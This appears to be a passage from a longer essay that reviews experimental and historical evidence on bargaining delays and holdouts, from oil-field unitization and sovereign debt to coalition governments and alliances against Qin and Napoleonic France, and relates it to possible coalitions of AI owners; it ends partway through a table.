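The largest improvement comes when the buyer does not need every owner. In a 2011 experiment by Cadigan and colleagues, a buyer bargained with three owners but needed only two of their plots. Each extra round cost the players 10% of their earnings. All 64 groups reached a deal, in 1.85 rounds on average, so delay cost them about 8.5%. In *Who's holding out?* (2018), Winn and McCarter studied a buyer and two owners with private values, and found that delay and failed deals cost them 18.8% of the available surplus. The loss fell to about 12% when the buyer could turn to a plot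 elsewhere, even though that plot was less valuable.

The parties would lose 18.8% if they made every deal about four years late at a discount rate of 5% a year, or two and a half months late at 100%. This conversion is useful because the length of a laboratory round is arbitrary. A delay of 1.85 rounds could stand for two weeks or two years, but an experiment can still measure the share of the surplus that bargainers waste.

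Winn and McCarter also found that the buyers caused much of the trouble. About 60% of the buyers' final offers were lower than the offer that would have maximised their own profit, while owners turned down profitable offers in about 23% of cases. An organiser who offers potential members too little can delay a coalition as effectively as a stubborn minority of owners.

In theory, owners want to sell last, and contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed remove much of that advantage. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* supports part of the theory, because contracts without this condition led to longer delays and more failures in its experiments. But when the two owners earned different amounts under those contracts, the first to bargain earned more, and most owners preferred to go first. These games had only two owners, who knew everyone's values and lost nothing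 by waiting. Collins and Isaac (2012), in *Holdout*, varied both the contracts and the information, and concluded that holdouts can reliably cause large losses.

Compelling owners to sell did no better than bargaining. When Winn and McCarter let some buyers force a sale through a simulated court, the players lost 19.4% of the surplus, slightly more than without compulsion. The players saved time but spent money trying to influence the price, and some owners had to sell land worth more to them than to the buyer. In Carl Kitchens and Alex Roomets's experiment with four owners, compulsory purchase and conditional contracts produced almost the same gains.

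DeSantis and colleagues had more success with a tax. Each of four owners named a price at which the buyer could take the plot, and paid tax on that price. A higher price made a sale less likely but raised the tax bill. Owners overstated their values even more often than before, but the buyer assembled the land at least 50% more often and the gains from trade rose by 124%. Each version of the game had only 30 negotiations. AI owners in different countries would also need someone to collect the tax and enforce the sale, and an owner who would not give up her goal at any price could not name a price.

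### One refusal or a majority

In Baron and Ferejohn's model of a legislature, members reach agreement in the first round under either majority or unanimity rule. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested this in *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013) and found that costly delay was greater under unanimity. This was partly because more people had to accept an offer, but individuals were also more likely to reject offers under unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock had argued.

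Suppose a proposer in a seven-member group needs three other votes under majority rule and all six under unanimity. If each person who gets an offer accepts with probability 0.9, a proposal passes 73% of the time under majority rule and 53% under unanimity. If unanimity also makes people choosier, so that they accept with probability 0.85, the unanimity figure falls to 38%. The average number of rounds is then 1.4 under majority rule and 2.7 under unanimity, and about 60% of the difference comes from the change in people's behaviour.

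In *Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining* (2015), Miller and Vanberg compared smaller and larger groups. First proposals failed more often in larger groups, and more often under unanimity. Many people refused anything below an equal share, and proposers in large groups asked for more relative to that share. Hoffman and Spitzer's groups of twenty may have done so well partly because their members could talk freely instead of voting on one person's proposal.

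When the prize is money, refusing less than an equal share is a simple rule that everybody understands. But if one owner contributes half the computing power and another a tenth, they can disagree about which share counts as equal, and both may refuse the same proposal on principle.

### Waiting for the deadline

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied when bargainers reach agreement. Pairs of students exchanged messages by computer about how to divide a prize, and got nothing if they failed to agree within a time limit of several minutes. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds. The terms differed between experiments, but agreements clustered just before the deadline in all of them.

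Rubinstein's model predicts that two bargainers will settle in the first minute, but it assumes that they lose something by waiting, and these students did not. The war of attrition model fits better. When neither side loses anything by waiting, its formula gives a concession rate of zero, so nobody gives in until the deadline gives them something to lose by waiting.

When a rival's resources compound, each month of delay hurts the owners a little more than the last, but they face no deadline, so no month is obviously the one in which to stop holding out. They could set their own deadline, but they could also extend it, whereas Roth and his colleagues ended the session whether or not the students were ready to agree.

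Higher costs of delay don't always make agreement more likely. McAdams describes two experiments on lawsuits, one by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey and the other by George Loewenstein and colleagues, in which making a trial more expensive did not significantly raise the rate of settlement. But Cadigan's players bargained less aggressively when delay was costly, so the evidence is mixed.

### Bargainers who want different things

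Nearly all the players in these experiments wanted money and could pay one another to give way. Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer made the stakes less financial in 1987 by adding an unpleasant task. One of two outcomes paid the pair $20 more in total, but required student A to hold a very bitter substance in her mouth for 20 seconds. Pairs chose that outcome in 16 of 18 cases when A was in control and in all 22 cases when B was. But people had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, so A was accepting some discomfort for money, not giving up a principle.

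Stewart Schwab's 1988 experiment is closer to a bargain between people with different priorities. Students played a union and a company negotiating over wages, holidays, noise and the company's right to move work elsewhere. Each side had a private sheet of points showing how much it cared about each issue, and the points counted towards the student's grade. As in Tomasik's example of the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, each side could gain by giving way on what mattered less to it. The students reached deals easily enough, but only 20% of the 108 contracts captured every possible gain. All the contracts dealt efficiently with noise, 65% with moving work and 31% with holidays. Schwab didn't pay his students, which may have weakened their effort.

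Disagreement about fairness was a bigger obstacle to settlement. Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case and half an hour to settle it. The students playing the injured party predicted that a judge would award $14,527 more than their opponents predicted. The actual award was $30,560. In a follow-up by Linda Babcock and colleagues, 94% of pairs settled when they read the case before learning which side they were on, but only 72% settled when they learned their side first. The result gives some support to agreeing on terms before people know which side those terms will favour. Owners of AI already know their goals and what they own, so they resemble the pairs who settled less often.

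In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested opposed moral commitments directly by asking Jewish settlers in the West Bank, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to react to hypothetical peace deals. Some participants believed that nobody should trade away the land or the right of return. Among them, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, whereas payments had led nearly every pair of Hoffman and Spitzer's students to agree. These participants became less opposed when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Nobody had to sign the deals or live under them, so the answers may exaggerate how firmly people would refuse. But the participants already held their values before the study, unlike students whose values are assigned by experimenters.

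## Recorded delays in oil fields, debt restructurings and land purchases

Students in laboratory experiments usually finish bargaining within an hour or two, but oil companies, indebted governments and property developers have spent years on agreements that needed many signatures. Economists have studied records of some of these talks. Most of the parties disagreed only about money, which should have made agreement easier for them than for AI owners with different final goals.

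### One oil reservoir, many owners

Oil flows underground, so a company that pumps from one plot also draws oil from beneath the plots around it. American landowners usually own the minerals under their land, but the law gives the oil to whoever brings it to the surface. Companies that lease neighbouring plots therefore drill too many wells and pump too fast. This lowers the underground pressure that pushes the oil up. As the pressure falls, gas dissolved in the oil escapes, the oil thickens, and much of it stays in the rock permanently.

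The companies can avoid this through unitization, in which one company runs the whole reservoir and all of them share the profits. With no competitors to race, the operator drills fewer wells and keeps the pressure up. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins (1985) report estimates of the gain in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*. A trade journal in the 1940s estimated that early unitization could raise recovery from one common type of field to between two and five times what unrestrained drilling would produce. Another journal estimated in 1957 that companies recovered 44% of the oil in fully unitized fields and 39% in partly unitized ones. Even that smaller difference amounts to 5 million barrels in a field of 100 million.

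Companies on the Slaughter field in west Texas tried and failed to form a single unit, and ended up with 28 separate operating areas. They drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to inject water and stop oil from crossing. These wells cost about $156 million and did not increase production.

The Slaughter oil field was not unusual. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, examined seven negotiations, which took four to nine years. In five of the seven, the companies could not all agree on how to share the profits and unitized only part of the field.

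### Why companies could not agree on shares

Each company's share depended on what its lease would contribute to the unit. A company learns about its own lease by drilling but can only guess at the rest of the field, and engineers interpret the same evidence differently. On the Prentice field in west Texas, their estimates of porosity, the fraction of the rock that is open space, differed by 60% to 100%. This helped delay agreement for nine years.

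Suppose a field would earn 100 if the companies drilled separately and 140 under one operator. The other companies estimate from public data that one company's lease accounts for 40% of the field, so they offer it 40% of 140, or 56. That company estimates from its private records that it could earn 60 alone, so it refuses, although a single operator would earn the companies 40 more in total. It could show the others its records, but they know that a company with a poor lease would also claim to have a good one.

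The companies could not sign first and correct the shares later. Once an operator has plugged some wells and used others to inject water, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, or which would have produced it without the unit. Libecap and Wiggins found no unit that revised its shares based on later production. Owners who pooled computing power and data to train AI models might have the same problem, because they could not easily tell afterwards what each would have achieved alone.

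Small companies with one very productive lease were the most likely to hold out, and the value of those leases was also the most uncertain. A large company with leases all over a field would offset its losses on some with gains on others, so it had more reason to sign quickly. If AI owners behave similarly, a small laboratory with one promising secret may be harder to bring into a coalition than a large company with many projects.

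Disputes faded as an oil field emptied, because everyone could see how much each lease had produced. Private agreements therefore usually came late in a field's life, when much of the gain from preserving its pressure was already lost.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who is lucky

Companies drilling on land owned by the US government did much better, usually agreeing to form a unit within about six months. Federal rules encouraged them to do so before they had found any oil, by extending the leases of those that joined and exempting them from a limit on how much land they could lease. Nobody knew yet which leases were valuable, so the companies could simply share profits according to acreage.

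Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only after companies had developed a field. From 1945, Oklahoma could force the remaining companies into a unit once those with 85% of the acreage had agreed, and it lowered the figure to 63% in 1951. Texas required unanimity. Libecap and Wiggins calculated how much of each state's oil came from fields with a single unit, using Wyoming, where most of the land is federal, to represent the federal rules:

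| Year | Wyoming: units before drilling | Oklahoma: a majority can compel | Texas: everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

These figures are shares of output, not of fields. The earliest Texas figure partly reflects antitrust laws that effectively made units illegal there until 1949. After controlling for field size and age, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that federal rules raised the unitized share by an average of 58 percentage points relative to Texas, and that Oklahoma's rules raised it by 37.

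Three states are too few to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the states' other differences. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization*, for example, attributes part of the difference between Texas and Oklahoma to patterns of land ownership. The federal fields offer a more direct comparison. Where companies had already developed a field before trying to unitize it, their talks dragged on or broke down just as they did in Texas, although the federal exemptions still applied. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, was discovered in 1917, but its owners did not unitize it until 1939.

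Oklahoma could compel dissenting owners to join a unit. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 had less than unanimous approval, with support ranging from 67% to 99%. Under the Texas rule, a single refusal would have prevented a unit covering the whole field. Balthrop and Schnier (2016), in *A regression discontinuity approach to measuring the effectiveness of oil and natural gas regulation*, compared production on either side of the state border to measure the effect of the different regulations. They found that Oklahoma's wells produced an average of 3,361 more barrels over their lifetimes.

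These results support the theory that people sign more readily before they know their own values. Owners of AI who cannot tell which of them will be ahead in five years are like the companies on unexplored land, but once one has a clear lead, they are more like the companies in Texas.

Holdouts can also block the laws that would compel them to join. In Texas, the small companies that refused to join units lobbied against compulsory unitization and defeated every bill for 26 years. Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, found that companies on the five largest fields discovered between 1926 and 1935 generally failed to agree on unitization or consolidation, and that output quotas emerged instead. Such stopgap agreements can create new holdouts. The quotas in Texas and Oklahoma let small leases produce more per acre than large ones. Small companies stood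 to lose this advantage in a full unit, so they insisted on keeping it as a condition of joining.

### Owners of oil and owners of gas

Companies also found it hard to agree when they owned different things. Prudhoe Bay in Alaska has a large pocket of gas above its oil. BP's leases lay mostly over the oil, while ARCO's and Exxon's lay mostly over the gas. No pipeline could carry the gas to market, so nobody knew how much it was worth relative to the oil. The companies began negotiating in 1969, a year after the field's discovery, and signed an agreement in 1977.

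BP, ARCO and Exxon never settled how much gas was worth a barrel of oil. They divided each substance separately. BP got 51% of the oil area and 14% of the gas area, while ARCO and Exxon each got 22% of the oil area and 42% of the gas area. Each company therefore wanted the field run to favor the substance it had a larger share of. ARCO and Exxon wanted to extract liquids from the gas and sell them, and BP wanted to put more of the gas back underground to push out more oil. In 1995 ARCO increased the liquids it sent down the oil pipeline, and BP cut its own shipments to offset the increase. ARCO then sent more, and BP offset that too. BP estimated that ARCO's plan would have reduced the field's final output by 60 to 80 million barrels.

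This is the closest of these cases to a coalition of owners with different goals. The companies all wanted money, though, so a reliable market price for the gas would have removed most of their disagreement. Owners who want different futures have no such price. Splitting the shares let the companies start work without resolving their dispute, as Christiano suggested people could do with their goals. However, they were still fighting over how to run the field 18 years later.

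Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that if a field contains substances that differ in kind, producing them without a unit, in which a single operator runs the field, can sometimes be better than any unit plan the owners could adopt.

### Governments that stop paying their lenders

When a government defaults on its debts, its creditors usually exchange their old bonds or loans for new ones worth less. Both sides gain from settling, because the country can borrow again and the creditors recover something. *Recovery Before Redemption* (Benjamin and Wright 2013) covers 112 defaults by 86 countries. The defaults took 8.5 years on average to settle, and half took more than 7.3 years. Creditors lost 51% of the value of their claims on average, weighted by the size of the debt.

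Longer defaults were correlated with larger losses (0.62), but this does not show that delay caused the losses. A country in worse trouble may need both a larger debt reduction and more time. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, suggests another explanation, that a government waits to show creditors how bad its position is and so obtains a larger reduction. Cramton's seller likewise waits to show that she values what she is selling.

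The delay also did not leave the countries with much less debt. The median country's ratio of debt to national income was 4 percentage points lower when it left default than when it entered, and the average country's was 1 point higher.

Estimates of the average delay in restructuring sovereign debt depend on which defaults economists count. *Deconstructing Delays in Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (Benjamin and Wright, 2018) reports an average of almost a decade, while an earlier study of a larger sample found 6.5 years.

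Creditors holding out also do not account for all of this time. In the model in *Recovery Before Redemption*, the creditors act as one and nobody has private information, yet the parties still wait to settle. The country pays mainly with new bonds, which are worth little while it is likely to default again, so both sides prefer to settle after it has recovered. Benjamin and Wright acknowledge that the evidence fits this only loosely. National output was on average 1.2% below its trend in the year of default and 0.4% above it in the year of settlement, but nearly four in ten defaults began when output was above trend.

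Their explanation is a version of Acemoglu's commitment problem and would apply to a two-member coalition as much as a large one. Partners who doubt an owner's promise of future output may wait until it is more believable, which may never happen if a rival is growing.

### Letting most creditors bind the rest

Creditors who refuse a settlement can still cause long delays. Argentina defaulted at the end of 2001. Most of its bondholders accepted reduced payments in 2005 and 2010, but some investment funds refused, sued in New York, and did not settle until 2016. Bonds issued under New York law had traditionally required every holder's consent to any change in what the government owed, so the majority could not force these funds to accept the reduced payments.

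Collective action clauses remove that veto by letting a large majority, often 75%, change the terms for everyone. Mexico included them in a bond sold under New York law in 2003, and most other governments that borrowed there soon did the same. But the holders of each bond issue voted separately, so a fund could buy enough of one small issue to block a change to it. Greece dealt with this in 2012 by passing a law that let a two-thirds majority across all its domestic-law bonds bind the rest, and it exchanged nearly all of them that spring. Some holders of its foreign-law bonds refused, and Greece paid them in full.

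In 2014, governments began using clauses that can count the votes of several bond issues together. Argentina used them in 2020 and restructured about 99% of the eligible foreign-law bonds within five months of its first offer. Its earlier default took much longer to settle, but the clauses were not the only difference between the two. In Greece's restructuring, a large repayment due in March 2012 also gave everyone a deadline.

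Majority clauses may also cause delay. Pitchford and Wright (2012), in *Holdouts in Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, modelled talks in which individual creditors hold up a settlement to get better terms. If every creditor must receive the same payment, nobody gains by holding up the others, but each can free ride on what the others spend on lawyers and negotiators. The creditors then waste less money on negotiating but may take longer to settle. With the model fitted to actual delays, collective mechanisms shortened simple, cheap restructurings but could double the delay in others.

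A coalition of AI owners would need someone to draft the agreement and recruit the members. A majority rule lets the coalition proceed despite members who refuse to sign, but it doesn't make anybody start the talks. The members could solve this by paying an organiser out of the coalition's gains.

### Land and used cars

Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz found that plots in Los Angeles that developers were about to combine sold for roughly 15% to 40% more than comparable land. Some of this premium may go to owners who hold out, as the theory of land assembly predicts, but some may arise because developers choose plots that are worth more to them, so it doesn't measure the effect of holding out alone.

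Divided land ownership has also slowed drilling in shale, which requires long horizontal wells that run beneath many plots. On and around the Fort Berthold Indian Reservation in North Dakota, past land policies left a mixture of tribal land and small private plots. Companies have exploited plots surrounded by tribal land sooner and more fully than other plots. Economists who compared more than 40,000 plots attribute the difference to subdivision, which made shale owners wait significantly longer to be paid.

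Projects that never happen are harder to count. If a developer needs eight plots, buys five and gives up, the land register records five ordinary sales and nothing about the plan to buy all eight.

The best evidence on failed deals comes from American wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers and from large companies. Each deal needs only two parties to agree. If the highest bid doesn't satisfy the seller, an auction house employee phones the two sides with offers until they agree or one gives up. Larsen (2021), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 of these negotiations and used the preceding auctions to help estimate what the cars were worth to each side.

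In a 2014 version of the work, Larsen estimated that 17% to 24% of the pairs failed to trade although both would have gained. The market lost 12% to 23% of the possible gains, about as much as it would lose if every worthwhile deal were delayed by two and a half to five years at a discount rate of 5% a year. Private information explains only part of this loss, because the best possible procedure under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would have captured nearly all the gains. Most of the loss had some other cause, such as dealers bargaining too aggressively.

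*Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, found that among employees who carried offers between parties, the best performers were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They did so by helping the parties agree faster, rather than by persuading parties who disagreed to keep talking.

These experienced traders bargain only over money for a standard product, and they still miss about one in five deals that would benefit both sides. If a coalition needed five separate agreements and each failed independently at this rate, all five would succeed only 25% to 39% of the time. But many of the dealers could buy another car the next day, so they had less reason to persist than AI owners who face a common threat.

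### The agreements missing from the record

An average of the time parties took to agree leaves out those who never agreed. Suppose 100 negotiations begin in the same year. Sixty succeed after an average of 5 years, and the other 40 are still unresolved after 20. The average delay is 5 years if we count only the completed agreements, but at least 11 if we include the unresolved talks at the 20 years they have already lasted, and it will keep rising while those talks continue.

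Benjamin and Wright's figure of 8.5 years has this bias because their data cover only defaults that countries had settled. The ratings agency Standard & Poor's, their source for the dates, also treats a default as over when it thinks no further settlement is likely soon. A default can therefore count as over while some creditors are still in court.

Wiggins and Libecap's finding of four to nine years in oil fields is also incomplete, since about 80% of Texas oil in 1975 still came from fields without a full unit. But the missing fields are not all bargaining failures, since some may have had a single owner who needed no contract, or too little to gain from one. Quick agreements can also go unrecorded, because parties who settle in a week leave few documents for economists to study.

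Even a complete list of failed talks would not show how many should have succeeded. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* explains that talks may fail because the parties bargained badly or because there was nothing to gain, and an outsider seldom knows what a deal was worth to each side. Most empirical studies of bargaining assume that parties never miss a worthwhile deal. Larsen could test that assumption because his data included failed negotiations as well as sales.

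For a coalition of AI owners, the number to estimate is the chance that they will have signed by a given date, counting coalitions that never form. The oil field data come closest to providing such an estimate, because Libecap and Wiggins measured agreement across whole states and not just among the companies that signed. In Texas, where unitizing a field required unanimous agreement, oil companies had known for 27 years that they could gain by it, yet four-fifths of the state's output still came from fields without a full agreement.

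## Governments, treaties and alliances against a growing rival

Oil companies, creditors and car dealers disagreed mostly about money. Political parties and states also disagree about what should happen, so their bargains are more like those between owners of AI with different goals. These bargains can decide who governs a country, what trade rules it accepts, or whether several states act together against a power that threatens all of them.

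### How long parties take to form a government

In a parliamentary democracy, a majority of elected members must support, or at least tolerate, the government. If no party has a majority, several parties usually have to agree on a programme and divide the ministries. Until they do, the old government stays on as a caretaker and, by convention, handles only routine business.

Bromo (2026), in *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments*, examined more than 900 caretaker periods in 34 democracies between 1945 and 2020. They averaged 60 days overall, 91 days when there was an election and 14 when there was not. These figures include campaign time because Bromo starts counting when the old government resigns, parliament dissolves or an election takes place, whichever comes first.

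*Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* measures how long governments took to form in 17 West European countries from 1945 to 2019, counting from election day when the talks followed an election. Fewer than 5% took more than three months. Parties in Greece, France and the United Kingdom normally finish within a week, while those in Belgium and the Netherlands take about three months on average. The average for Western Europe rose from about a month between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s to about two months between the late 1990s and the late 2010s.

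Belgium holds the record for the longest peacetime period without a government. Its parties took 194 days to form a government after the 2007 election and 541 days after the election of 13 June 2010, more than a third of a four-year term. Guinness World Records' *Longest time without a government in peacetime* also gives a figure of 589 days, counted from the previous prime minister's resignation. The parties disagreed about how to divide power between the national government and the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parts of the country. They reached a budget agreement in late November 2011, the day after Standard & Poor's cut Belgium's credit rating. The Flemish nationalist party that held the most seats stayed out of the six-party government.

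The Brussels region has had similar trouble. Its government needs a majority among both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of the regional parliament, so either group can block a coalition. According to Euronews' *What the hell is this mess* (2026), this rule held up agreement for more than 600 days after the election of June 2024.

### What lengthens the talks

Golder's *Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process* (2010) studied 16 West European countries from 1944 to 1998. Uncertainty about which governments the parties would accept always delayed agreement. Having more parties, or wider ideological differences between them, caused delay only when there was enough uncertainty. This fits Rubinstein's model, in which bargainers who know each other's preferences agree at once. Lower uncertainty also helps explain why parties settle faster between elections, when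 they have recently worked together and know more about what the others want.

Wide differences need not slow talks if the parties care about different things, as Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists do. Ecker and Meyer (2017), in *Coalition Bargaining Duration in Multiparty Democracies*, examined 303 attempts to form a coalition in 19 European countries. They expected parties to finish sooner if they prioritized different areas, had similar ideologies, were already in government, or had long-serving leaders. They found that these party characteristics mattered even after allowing for the wider political situation.

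Parties sometimes try to save time by agreeing before an election to govern together. In Sweden in 2018, four centre-right parties had done this but won only 143 of the 349 seats. Two of them refused to govern with the support of the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats, and the talks lasted 134 days. *Pre-electoral coalitions* combines a statistical analysis and 37 interviews with people involved in the Swedish talks, including party leaders. It concludes that such agreements can cause delay when the allies fall short of a majority, because they must first decide whether to abandon one another. AI owners who form a small alliance early could face the same problem if they later need a partner whom some members have promised to exclude.

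Voting procedures also affect how long the talks take. Bromo found longer caretaker periods in countries where parliament must approve a government after its appointment. In Bulgaria in 2021, the constitution required the president to dissolve parliament after three failed attempts to form a government. It took three elections and 254 days to form a coalition. A deadline that leads to a new election may therefore add months to the talks.

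Time spent negotiating can be useful. *Coalition Bargaining Time and Governments' Policy-Making Productivity* (2024) found that coalitions that bargained for longer passed more economic reforms. Longer talks also reduced the harm that ideological conflict within a government did to reform. The parties may have settled disputes early that would otherwise have blocked reforms later. Another possible explanation is that parties with ambitious plans both negotiate for longer and pass more reforms.

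Parties forming a government have two advantages over owners of AI. They usually need only a majority, and public services continue while they talk. Continued services also reduce the pressure to settle, which may be one reason the Belgian parties could disagree for so long.

### Trade agreements and the number of partners

When states negotiate a trade agreement, no parliament can outvote a reluctant member. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long*, Moser and Rose (2012) measured the time from the announcement of talks to agreement for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The average was 28 months, and some took several times as long.

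They estimated how the chance that unfinished talks will conclude at any given time depends on who is negotiating. In their main model, this chance is proportional to

*N*^(−0.642),

where *N* is the number of partners. Doubling the number therefore cuts the chance by about 36%. With 20 partners instead of two, it falls to less than a quarter of its former level. If the partners come from different regions of the world, the chance is about half as large as it would be if they shared a region.

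Countries that were richer or more open to trade finished negotiating sooner. Similar income levels made no measurable difference. Countries that already exported a lot to one another did not settle faster, although they might seem to have more to gain from an agreement. The results suggest that delay depends more on how complicated the talks are than on how much the partners would gain by finishing, but existing exports are only a rough measure of that gain.

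The worldwide talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, have also become longer:

| Round | Started | Participants | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | No overall agreement |

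The number of countries only partly explains how long a round takes. Torquay had more participants than the Dillon round but took a third of the time. Later rounds also covered more subjects, including farming, services and patents, where countries disagree about how to run their economies as well as how high a tariff should be. In the Doha round, members were supposed to accept everything as a single package. They agreed on customs procedures in 2013 only by separating that subject from the rest.

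Moser and Rose's average, like the average for settled debts, leaves out talks that never produced an agreement. These include the talks on a Free Trade Area of the Americas, which 34 countries abandoned in the mid-2000s after years of negotiation.

### Why the Montreal Protocol was quick

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. It took effect at the start of 1989, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

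Several features of the problem made agreement easier. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits by 1986. Producers expected to be able to sell substitutes. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. It also estimated that the United States would gain more than $1.3 trillion even if it alone cut its use, which fits Olson's case of a member who gains enough to pay the whole cost.

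The treaty's design dealt with free riding and holdouts:

- It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.
- It took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use, had ratified it, so no single small country could block it.
- It gave developing countries ten more years to make the cuts, and from 1990 richer members paid towards their costs.
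- It began by halving the use of the main CFCs over about a decade. Members could then tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without another round of ratification.

The nine months of formal talks followed a much longer delay. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In the early 1980s, the United States and its allies wanted other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, as they had already done. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which its producers could easily meet because they had spare capacity. Each side proposed rules that would cost the other more. Both sides signed a convention in 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

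The bargaining delay was 13 years if we count from 1974, although governments did not know in the 1970s that they would all gain from an agreement. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage kept building up after the treaty. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066. The participants all wanted an intact ozone layer and disagreed mainly about who should pay for it. The treaty is therefore better evidence about how to reduce holdouts than about how people with opposed goals reach agreement.

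### Do states unite against an expanding power?

Balance-of-power theory, an old idea in international relations, predicts that states will unite against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. If this were reliable, coalitions would form when they were most needed, however much their members disagreed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory outside modern Europe, the source of most earlier evidence, using eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. The cases include Assyria, Rome and Qin, which overcame most of their neighbours, and Persia, which failed to conquer the Greek cities.

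Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a tendency towards balance. States often recognised the danger and tried to resist it, but they left the fighting to others, were unsure which neighbour threatened them most, or could not adopt the reforms that had made the rival strong. The outcome depended heavily on whether the expanding power could govern what it conquered and use it for further wars. Eight selected cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that a common threat is not enough to produce a working coalition.

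*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes a review of four books on the subject that reached a similar conclusion. Strong versions of the theory do not fit the evidence, but a weaker version may if it claims only that states feel pressure to balance, not that a balance will result.

### Six states against Qin

In the fourth century BCE, seven large states were competing for control of China. Qin, the westernmost, began reforms in 356 BCE under its minister Shang Yang. It gave land and rank to successful soldiers, rewarded farmers who produced more, and governed through appointed officials instead of hereditary lords. Qin could therefore tax newly conquered districts and recruit soldiers there.

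Five of the other states joined forces against Qin in 318 BCE. Only three did much of the fighting, and Qin defeated them the next year. In 316 BCE it conquered the fertile Sichuan basin, which gave it grain and a route into Chu, the large state to the south.

According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about two centuries later, Qin then broke up an alliance between Chu and Qi, the state furthest to the east. Qin's envoy offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is a few hundred metres) to abandon Qi. After Chu did so, he claimed to have promised only six. Chu attacked Qin by itself in 312 BCE, was defeated and lost more territory. The details may be embellished, but the alliance did collapse.

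A later coalition of Qi, Han and Wei did better. It fought Qin from 298 to 296 BCE, broke through Qin's main defensive pass and forced it to return land. But the allies then pursued their own conquests. Qi annexed the smaller state of Song in 286 BCE, which alarmed its neighbours so much that two years later they joined Qin, the more dangerous rival, in attacking Qi. Qi lost almost all its territory for five years and never fully recovered.

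In 260 BCE Qin destroyed the main army of Zhao, its strongest remaining opponent, after Qi had refused to lend Zhao grain. Wei and Chu saved Zhao's capital in 257 BCE, and another coalition defeated Qin in 247 BCE. The last coalition failed in 241 BCE. Qin then conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221 BCE. Qi had stayed out of the fighting for decades while Qin attacked the states closer to it, and it surrendered almost without a battle.

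Most of the damage came from defection and free riding. The states could form a coalition within months when they chose to, but none of their coalitions lasted more than a few years. Victoria Hui's *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007) stresses Qin's own part in this, including its reforms, deceptions and skill in dividing its opponents.

Qin's gains also compounded. Each conquest gave it more soldiers and taxes and left fewer states to oppose it. Sima Qian reports that in 246 BCE Han tried to exhaust Qin by sending an engineer to persuade it to dig an enormous canal. Qin discovered the plot but finished the canal, which irrigated a large area of poor land and supported further campaigns. Qin's growth was still slow by modern standards. The other states had 97 years between their first large coalition and the end of the wars, and they won some of the battles.

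### Six coalitions to reach a lasting alliance

France went to war with Austria in April 1792, and Prussia soon joined Austria. Britain, Spain and the Dutch entered the war in 1793. It took the opponents of France almost 22 years, through several coalitions, to agree on an alliance that would hold until the war was over:

| Coalition | How the allies failed or succeeded | What happened to French power |
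|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–1797 | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, and Austria in 1797 | France took Belgium and the west bank of the Rhine, and made the Dutch its dependants |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Russia stopped fighting after 1799, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 | France kept these gains and controlled much of Italy |
| Third, 1805 | Prussia stayed out, and one Austrian army surrendered before the Russians arrived | France took control of western and southern Germany |
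| Fourth, 1806–1807 | Austria stayed out, and Prussia lost its main armies before the Russians arrived | Prussia lost about half its territory |
| Fifth, 1809 | Prussia stayed out, Russia was formally France's ally, and a British landing came three weeks after Austria's defeat | Austria lost more than three million subjects |
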